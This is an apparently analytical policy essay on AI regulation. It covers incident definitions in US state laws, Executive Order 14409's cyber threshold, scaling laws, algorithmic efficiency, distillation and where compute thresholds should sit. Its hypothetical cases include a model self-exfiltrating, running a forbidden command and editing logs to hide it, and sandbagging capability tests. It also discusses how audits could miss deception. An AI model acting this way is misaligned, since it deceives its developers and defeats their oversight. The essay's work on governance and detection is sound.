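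The third harm in the state laws is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This wording proves little about whether legislators believed that models have goals, even though "evade" usually describes something that is trying to get away. The model is the grammatical subject of every harm on the list, including "providing expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which a tool can do. An inspector could apply the phrase by checking whether the developer can still find the model, change it and switch it off. Under that test, a model that has copied itself to a server where the developer can do none of these things has evaded control, whatever the cause. A lawyer might object that an escape caused by a software fault is an accident and not an evasion, and no court seems to have decided the point.

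The second harm includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This is a harder problem because most of these crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. A person who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake, for example, is not a thief. So the definition seems to depend on intention, though it is the intention of a hypothetical human. Juries already infer intention from conduct, and a regulator could likewise infer what a human who acted as the system did would have intended, without deciding whether the system itself intended anything. Suppose an AI system that pays a company's bills sends money to the wrong account. If it misread one digit, a human who did the same would have made a mistake. But if it found a password it was not supposed to use, disguised the payment as a refund and tried another route after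 the bank blocked the first, a jury would probably convict a human who did the same.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* and the Californian and Illinois laws use the same wording for one kind of critical safety incident, which developers must report. In such an incident, a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". The incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

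An investigator could test for deception much as one tests for goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a company lets a model write software on its internal network and logs every command it runs. The log shows nothing unusual, but a separate record of network traffic shows that the model ran a forbidden command and then edited the log. The investigator can rerun the task with the forbidden command made unnecessary, or with the log locked. If the model edits logs everywhere, including harmless entries, it probably has a habit of tidying files. If it edits only the entries that would get it stopped, and looks for another way to hide them when the log is locked, the investigator can predict its behaviour better by assuming it is deceptive. This doesn't require crediting the model with a plan, just as biologists call an insect deceptive for looking like a dead leaf without assuming that it has one.

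Someone who regards AI systems as agents will reply that behaviour is weak evidence, because a capable model may recognise the repeated task as a test and behave well. This is a good reason to collect evidence from inside the model too, which the definition allows. Someone who regards AI as a tool will object to the word "deceptive", but has little reason to object to a report that a model's false logs have stopped a company from monitoring it.

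The Code of Practice uses the most direct language about goals. It lists tendencies that developers should consider when they look for sources of risk, including misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "power-seeking". A model can't resist a change to its goals unless it has some, at least in the behavioural sense, but developers can consider that possibility without assuming it. For example, a developer can report that it changed a model's instructions, checked for traces of the old behaviour and found none.

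### Behaviour that the regulator never sees

The wording can be applied without a theory of minds, but somebody has to observe the behaviour, and that will usually be the developer. If a model successfully deceives its developer, the reporting deadlines don't start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened.

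Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so officials must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Illinois went further, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents, and the company can't make their pay depend on the result. However, the auditors check whether the company has complied with the law and don't have to test the model themselves, so they could approve a well-run company whose model had deceived all of its staff.

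The definition of an incident also leaves out some near misses. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server through a connection somebody had left open, without deceiving or hurting anyone, the developer would apparently not have to report it. People who fear misalignment would regard this as one of the most important events of the year. People who fear misuse have a similar complaint, because a foreign intelligence service could steal a model and the theft would not count until someone got hurt.

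An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE bill was broader. It listed theft or escape of the weights, and also a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. An inspector could apply this test by comparing what the user requested with what the model did, without deciding whether anything was deceptive. But AI systems do many small things that nobody requested, such as installing missing software, and people could argue at length over which of these show an increased risk. The final wording gives developers a narrower duty but results in fewer warnings.

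The Institute for Law & AI found in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the scope of the Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on one uncertain definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told EU officials about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

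### A threshold defined by one danger

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests that measure only their "advanced cyber capabilities".

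The order creates a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. By its terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a company that ignores the scheme faces bad publicity but no legal penalty.

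The order treats AI as something that people use. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It doesn't mention models that evade their developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes a shift from public discussion of AI safety to national security assessments of what models can do in cyber operations.

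This method clearly serves its purpose better than counting operations does. A small model that is unusually good at hacking could pass the cyber test even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a huge model that can't hack would avoid needless scrutiny. The tests may also help people who fear misalignment, because a model trying to break out of a company's network would often need the same skills as a human hacker.

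But the test would miss a model that knows a great deal about viruses and little about computer networks. A model that already has access to its developer's code could also mislead staff about what it is doing there without hacking anything. And a test of ability shows what a model can do when asked, whereas people who fear misalignment want to know what it does unasked. Compute thresholds don't show that either, but they bring the model under rules that require a large developer to look into it.

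Classified tests are also hard for developers to plan for. They can calculate their training compute in advance, but they can't predict the result of a test whose contents and pass mark are secret. The government has a reason for the secrecy, since a public test of hacking ability could teach attackers something and would let developers train their models to get a particular score.

These limits matter less while the list of covered models is used only for cyber defence. They would matter more if Congress later used the same list to decide who must test models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks, because the first model to pose one of those risks might not be on it.

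## How well does training compute track each kind of danger?

A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if training compute is related to danger. More compute lowers a model's error at predicting text, lower error usually comes with greater ability, and greater ability usually brings greater risk. The first of these links is the best measured and is the same for every kind of danger. The other two depend on whether the danger is a person misusing a model or a model having unintended goals.

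### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is an observed relation between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one in four, the loss is 1.39, and if it gave one in two, the loss is 0.69. Averaged over a large body of text, loss falls roughly as a power of training compute:

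loss ≈ k × (training compute)^(−a)

Researchers fit the constants k and a to small training runs and use them to predict the loss of much larger ones. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent.

Harm depends on what a model can do, and abilities don't improve evenly as loss falls. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and that some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. This is partly because of how people measure success. If a task has 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Making a weapon and escaping from a company's network are both long tasks of this sort,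 so a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting when a model will be able to do either.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure ability more directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, or at Google DeepMind. They gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and fitted this equation:

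expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. One number per model predicted most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models, for example, tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that used images. A developer can evidently make a model unusually good at a particular skill, and someone who fears misuse may care about only one skill, such as hacking.

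Scaling laws don't cover harm or goals. A low loss means that a model predicts text well, but it doesn't indicate whether the model would help a poisoner or whether later training has given it a goal its developers didn't intend.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her verdict that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a summary for policymakers from Cohere, which itself develops language models. It argues that many factors besides compute affect a model's abilities, and that the risk it poses also depends on much more than those abilities.

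Some of the evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats in images, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. But a graphics chip does far more arithmetic than a processor core, so the number of operations may have fallen much less than the number of cores and chips. Cohere also lists small models that beat large ones, such as an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But a small model can still use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. The better evidence is that cleaner data, new model designs and improvements after pre-training have all raised ability without a matching rise in compute.

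On the second claim, Cohere compares AI with medicine. Doctors treat a baby below a certain birth weight as at risk because good evidence links that weight to harm, but regulators have no such evidence about the number of operations used to train a model. Two models with the same training compute can differ in their training data, their safeguards and where people use them.

Heim and Koessler accept that all three links in the chain from compute to risk are imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They reply that a first filter doesn't need to be accurate. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act picks out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for risk assessments, although the number of users doesn't measure harm either. They also object that Hooker misdescribes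 the existing rules, which mostly use thresholds to trigger reporting and testing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly concludes that training compute predicts risk poorly and may work best as an easy initial screen, if regulators use it at all. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

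The dispute is about the kind of mistake a filter makes. If it flags a harmless model, the tests will clear the model and the developer will have lost some time and money, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody is required to run the tests. Heim and Koessler's reply answers the first problem well. The seriousness of the second depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, and several developments have been putting more capable models below it.

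People who fear misalignment have their own reason to accept training compute as a crude measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, defends compute thresholds by arguing that tests for dangerous abilities miss unknown failures. An official who fears a biological weapon can test whether a model helps people make one, but someone who fears behaviour that nobody has yet seen doesn't know what to test for and may prefer to measure compute. However, nobody can easily check whether compute tracks an unknown danger.

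### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that efficiency improves by about 3 to 4 times a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, estimates 16 to 60 times a year.

Much of the gap arises because the figures measure different things. The higher ones measure catching up, or how fast the least compute needed to match a given score falls once one model has reached it. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before. The median rate of improvement is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is close to 60. The individual rates run from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some of the lines pass through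 only two models. The analysis forecasts perhaps 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments thought even the lower headline figures somewhat high, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for algorithmic progress of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, so "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading name.

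Who can afford an old capability depends heavily on how fast training efficiency is estimated to improve. Heim and Koessler put the price of the chips for 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the same capability takes 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later and costs about $8 million. At tenfold a year it costs $700,000, and at sixtyfold, less than $20,000. These figures don't include salaries or failed experiments, or account for the falling price of chips.

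The falling cost of training a model with a given ability especially weakens a compute threshold as a protection against misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world. If a $70 million model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a cheaper model can do the same two years later, when people will be just as vulnerable to infection.

Loss of control depends more on how a system compares with the people and software guarding it, so a system with abilities first reached two years earlier should usually be easier to contain. The most able systems are also likely to keep coming from large training runs, because some improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at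 3 × 10^16. Those runs were tiny, and the pattern may not hold at the size of a frontier model. Training compute would also become a worse guide to this danger over time if some fixed level of ability, such as being able to spread across badly protected computers, were enough for a system to escape lasting control, because systems with that ability would become cheap to train as well.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

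In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training until around September 2024. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

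Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because developers were increasing compute for reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and OpenAI was acquiring many more chips.

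The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale, shows how loosely compute and capability now correspond. These figures come from a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
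| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performs far better than GPT-4 but used less than a third of the training compute. It matches Grok 4, within the margin of error, with about 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below the European compute threshold and GPT-5 falls below the American one, although the European Commission can still classify a model on other grounds.

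Heim and Koessler partly foresaw this in 2024, when they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training were worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch's tenfold figure is within that range. Heim and Koessler doubted that such methods would let a model skip several generations, but a tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

People who fear misuse can treat reinforcement learning as one more way to get ability from less compute. It also worries people who fear misalignment, because it rewards a system for reaching outcomes, and they expect this part of training to produce unintended aims. A compute threshold counts operations the same way whether they are spent on reinforcement learning or on predicting text. A developer could therefore shift a large share of its training from text prediction to reinforcement learning while the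 total stayed the same or even fell. But nobody has shown that more reinforcement learning makes systems more misaligned in general, and well-chosen rewards could make them more reliable.

### Inference compute

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute to run it, which is called inference. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the shift toward using more compute for inference changes how governments can govern AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the laws that use training compute and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

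Users can get better results from a model without more training compute by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by having it try many times and keeping the best result. If a model finds a working way into a computer system on 5 per cent of its attempts, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where the attacker learns at once whether an attempt succeeded, but less well for designing a pathogen, where somebody would have to test each design in a laboratory.

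The cost of repeated attempts gives some protection against misuse. Fifty attempts take about 50 times as much computing as one, and a criminal who rents the model from its developer has to pay for them and risks attracting attention. Neither the expense nor the risk of attention is likely to be a serious obstacle for a government's intelligence service.

A company that has just trained a frontier model already owns the chips to run many copies of it at once. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B sustained about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 for this model, so the cluster could in theory produce about eight million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, that is about 160,000 copies. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it, so the real number would be well below this,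 but it could still far exceed the number of employees the company has to watch them.

This matters most for loss of control. One system with an unintended aim may be easy to catch, but thousands of copies working on a company's own code can divide up a task, check one another's work and repeat the same mistake in many places. This work doesn't add to the model's training compute, and it can happen before the model has any customers who could misuse it.

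A training compute threshold doesn't capture much of what an AI company does with its chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. A threshold can still help regulators identify such a company, as California's does by triggering a duty to report on internal use. *Beyond Training* similarly accepts thresholds for screening models, but not for governing what people do with them afterwards.

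### Distillation and open weights

Developers with few chips can improve their own model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow ability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the efficiency gain was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

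The distillation itself takes very little computing. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/13,000 of the European threshold. The smaller model's original training took far more, but someone who downloads the model for free doesn't have to repeat it.

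Saving training compute on only a narrow set of skills can be enough for misuse, since a criminal who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need a model that is also good at law and poetry. But frontier developers make dangerous skills harder to copy by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can also keep their best models from the public. For misalignment, the worry is that a model that copies a stronger one may pick up its unintended tendencies as well as its skills, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

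Distillation is one reason that open-weight models stay close behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that, from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones. The true lag may be longer, because *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. It also describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

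A threshold that leads to good safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, after which criminals can run a similar model without the safeguards. Those months help if defenders use them to fix software, but they help less against a weapon that nobody knows how to defend against. People who fear loss of control have more to gain from the delay, because the developer of the closed model sees each new level of ability first and can warn others. But if a system with that ability turns out to pursue its own aims, it will be far harder to withdraw once thousands of people have downloaded it.

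### Narrow biological models

Some models work only with biological data. They might predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or propose new sequences with a property that a researcher wants. Nobody attributes goals to these models, but people could misuse them to design a more dangerous toxin or virus. Because they pose only one of the two dangers, they are a good test of whether a threshold can serve both groups.

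Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences if it used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute cost about $70,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. They reported that only one model was estimated to have passed this threshold by July 2024. The threshold lapsed with the order. The European and state thresholds apply to general-purpose models, so they can exclude a model that only does biology, no matter how much compute it used.

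Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structures. These tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Data quality also matters much more to their abilities, and researchers had not established scaling laws for them. Heim and Koessler thought the case for a threshold was somewhat better for language models trained on large amounts of biological data, although evidence on how those scale was also scarce.

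A specialised tool mainly helps people who are already skilled, because the user has to know which designs are worth making and then make them in a laboratory. A novice would get more from a general-purpose model that explains each step, and an AI agent built on such a model might one day operate the specialised tool for the novice. In that case, a threshold for general-purpose models would cover the agent but not the tool, even though the danger comes from combining them.

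A high compute threshold would not catch an expert using a specialised biological model. Addressing that risk requires either a much lower threshold for biological models or rules that don't depend on compute, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Someone worried only about misaligned AI would have no reason to want the 10^23 threshold for biological models restored.

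## Where should a threshold sit, and should it rise or fall over time?

A fixed compute threshold covers different models over time. Developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Ordinary training runs also grow, so models that no longer worry anyone can end up above it. Legislators can lower the threshold, raise it or leave it alone. Fear of misuse might seem to be a reason to lower it, and fear of misalignment a reason to raise it.

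### Three places to put a threshold

Heim and Koessler compare thresholds above, at and below the frontier, using figures for mid-2024. A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, covered only models larger than those already in use. Such models may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, and watching them gives officials the earliest warning. A threshold this high burdens very few companies, but it can miss existing models that are dangerous. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at this level, at 10^26 operations.

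A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, also covered the best existing models. Heim and Koessler thought this defensible because some of those models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and governments might want to check companies' assurances about them. The EU chose this option. Its AI Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. If so, the European Commission has to keep updating its threshold as the frontier moves.

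A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25, was the cautious choice. It leaves a wide margin for error, but it also requires paperwork and tests from companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold this low could become the right choice later if society adapted too slowly to more capable models. They also suggested that regulators could allow a margin of about a factor of ten for future methods of improving models after pre-training.

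### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

The main reason to lower a threshold is that algorithms become more efficient. If a capability needs a third as much compute each year as the year before, cutting the threshold to a third each year keeps it tied to the same capability. Heim and Koessler treat this as the fastest fall that could be necessary, since society may get better at coping with that capability. Hospitals might improve their defences against hackers, for example. But if terrorist groups multiplied, or if AI helped attackers more than defenders, a weaker model could do damage that used to take a stronger one, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improved.

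Regulators set a threshold partly because they don't know which models are dangerous. If tests show that models just above it pose little risk, they might raise it to concentrate on larger ones. They might also raise it to save money. As training gets cheaper, start-ups and universities can afford to train models above the threshold, so they have to comply with the rules and officials have more developers to supervise.

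More efficient hardware makes a training run affordable to more developers, but it doesn't make the resulting model any less capable or dangerous. Heim and Koessler concede that regulators who raise the threshold because training has become cheaper accept more risk. They suspect that the AI Act reflects a misunderstanding of this point, because it directs the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold.

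### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, needs 10^26 operations today, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. The largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, and that figure grows fivefold a year. A legislature sets a threshold of 10^26, which covers every model with the capability and equals one-fifth of the largest run. After *t* years:

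compute the capability needs = 10^26 / 3^t

largest training run = 5 × 10^26 × 5^t

The table shows the position after three years and repeats the calculation with efficiency improving sixfold a year. That rate is not extreme, since the estimates in the previous section ranged from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

| | Today | After three years, threefold gains | After three years, sixfold gains |
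|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the capability needs | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One-fifth of the largest run | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 |

With threefold gains, the fixed threshold misses dangerous models that use between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations. A developer can produce one with 1/27 of the compute that would trigger any duty, or with 1/216 if the gains are sixfold.

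How many models the fixed threshold catches needlessly depends on whether the capability is still dangerous. Nearly every up-to-date general-purpose model above 10^26 will have the capability, so if it is still dangerous, the threshold catches almost none needlessly. But if people have learned to defend against it and only models near the new frontier are a threat, a threshold at one-fifth of the largest run would be enough. The fixed threshold would then also catch every model between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^28, a 125-fold range, for no benefit.

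In this example, a threshold that follows the capability and one that follows the largest run both start at 10^26. Three years later, they differ by a factor of about 3,400 with threefold gains and 27,000 with sixfold gains, so a single threshold can't follow both for long.

### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a more capable model. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contribute to these effects.

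A small company in the example above that can afford 10^25 operations has a tenth of the compute it needs today to reach the dangerous capability. With threefold yearly efficiency gains, it can get there in just over two years without spending more, which is the access effect. By then, others will have had the capability for two years. After three years, the company with the largest run does 125 times as many operations as it does today, and each one counts for 27 times as much. Matching its model with today's methods would take about 3,400 times as much compute as today's largest run, so the model may have an ability that nobody has seen before.

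Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover new capabilities first, so it is especially important for them to test for dangers and share what they find. Governments can then prepare defences before the capabilities spread. They need to prepare because regulators can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely as a capability comes to require less compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for 3.7 × 10^24 operations cost about $2.6 million and those for 4.6 × 10^23 about $320,000. With a threshold at the lower figure, a regulator would have to find and supervise a very large number of possible developers.

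### Does misuse call for a falling threshold and misalignment for a rising one?

A criminal needs only a good-enough model, so a threshold aimed at misuse should fall as the compute needed to reach that fixed level of capability falls. A threshold aimed at misalignment should instead rise with the newest systems, because a misaligned system has to outmatch its guards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a counterexample, because it fears misalignment and wants low limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and have officials monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training Llama 3 405B took 38 times as many operations as the ban would allow. Most thresholds in this debate are used to select models for closer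 scrutiny, whereas MIRI's upper threshold is a ceiling. A low ceiling makes sense if nobody knows how capable a system must be to escape human control for good and there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

Even that ceiling would not be enough by itself. In the worked example, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce the dangerous capability after about four years if training efficiency triples each year, or after about two and a half years if it increases sixfold each year. MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, which would slow these gains.

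Some people who fear misuse can also accept a rising threshold. A computer security researcher, for example, might expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. A model that can break into most hospital networks this year may be harmless in three years if hospitals have used similar models to find and repair the flaws in their software. This researcher would rather have officials spend their time on models that can find new flaws. The same person might want a falling threshold for biological weapons, because weaknesses in the human immune system are harder to repair than flaws in software.

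A small formula separates these opinions better than the question of goals does. Suppose that efficiency improves *e*-fold a year. Suppose also that defences improve, so that serious harm requires a more capable model each year, one that would take *d* times as much compute to train if methods stayed the same. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and follows the danger is then:

threshold after *t* years = 10^26 × (d / e)^t

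Let *e* be 3. If defences don't improve at all, *d* is 1 and the threshold falls to 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. If *d* is 3, improvements in defence and efficiency cancel out, and the threshold stays where it is. If defences keep pace with the frontier, which gains threefold from efficiency and fivefold from larger runs, *d* is 15 and the threshold rises to 1.25 × 10^28 over the same three years.

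MIRI and the security researcher disagree about *d*. MIRI's proposal makes sense if the danger begins at a fixed but unknown level of capability and defences don't improve much, while the researcher's makes sense if only new capabilities are dangerous. Either set of conditions could hold whether the harm starts with a person's aim or a model's. Someone who fears misalignment would also accept a rising threshold if they believed that companies will get steadily better at monitoring their systems.

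Beliefs about whether AI systems have goals still matter when regulators decide whether to trust the evidence for raising a threshold. Heim and Koessler warn that companies or deceptive models could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on, a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose every model just above the threshold fails a hacking test. An official who thinks of models as tools will check whether the company ran the test honestly and skilfully, and if it did, can raise the threshold. Another official, who thinks a model may hide its abilities, will want further evidence, perhaps from inside the model. These officials could raise the threshold at different speeds even if they agree about *d*.

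### How many models would a threshold cover?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, will be trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first that Epoch identified was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimated the size of future record training runs from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of a run. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below the record roughly as it had been since 2010.

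| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest chip cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The middle projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. If developers keep getting more capability from less pre-training, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, fewer models could pass 10^26 and more capable ones could appear below it. Epoch's counts also leave out many smaller models. When Epoch published the projections, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models.

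Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. In Epoch's middle scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Officials could probably read a few hundred notices over several years, but they would struggle to supervise thorough tests of that many models. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. That conclusion is sound with respect to workload, but it doesn't show whether the older models have become safe.

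### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaked to the press. The bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to this threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

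David Sacks discussed the 10^25-FLOPs threshold again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the level of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small developers.

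Sacks has a point about the distance from the frontier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler counted models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations as frontier models. If the leading models now use about 10^27, a threshold of 10^25 has become a cautious one, well below the frontier, without anybody deciding that it should. At 2024 prices, the chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise.

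But models trained with about 10^25 operations are less capable only compared with the newest ones. Kimi K2.5, which was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, is far more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Someone worried about models reaching a fixed level of capability could conclude from the same evidence that 10^25 is too high. Sacks's objection works best if only the newest models are dangerous, but a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer because a better one exists. Amodei's case for legislation, as EconoTimes reports it, includes biological attacks as well as loss of human control.

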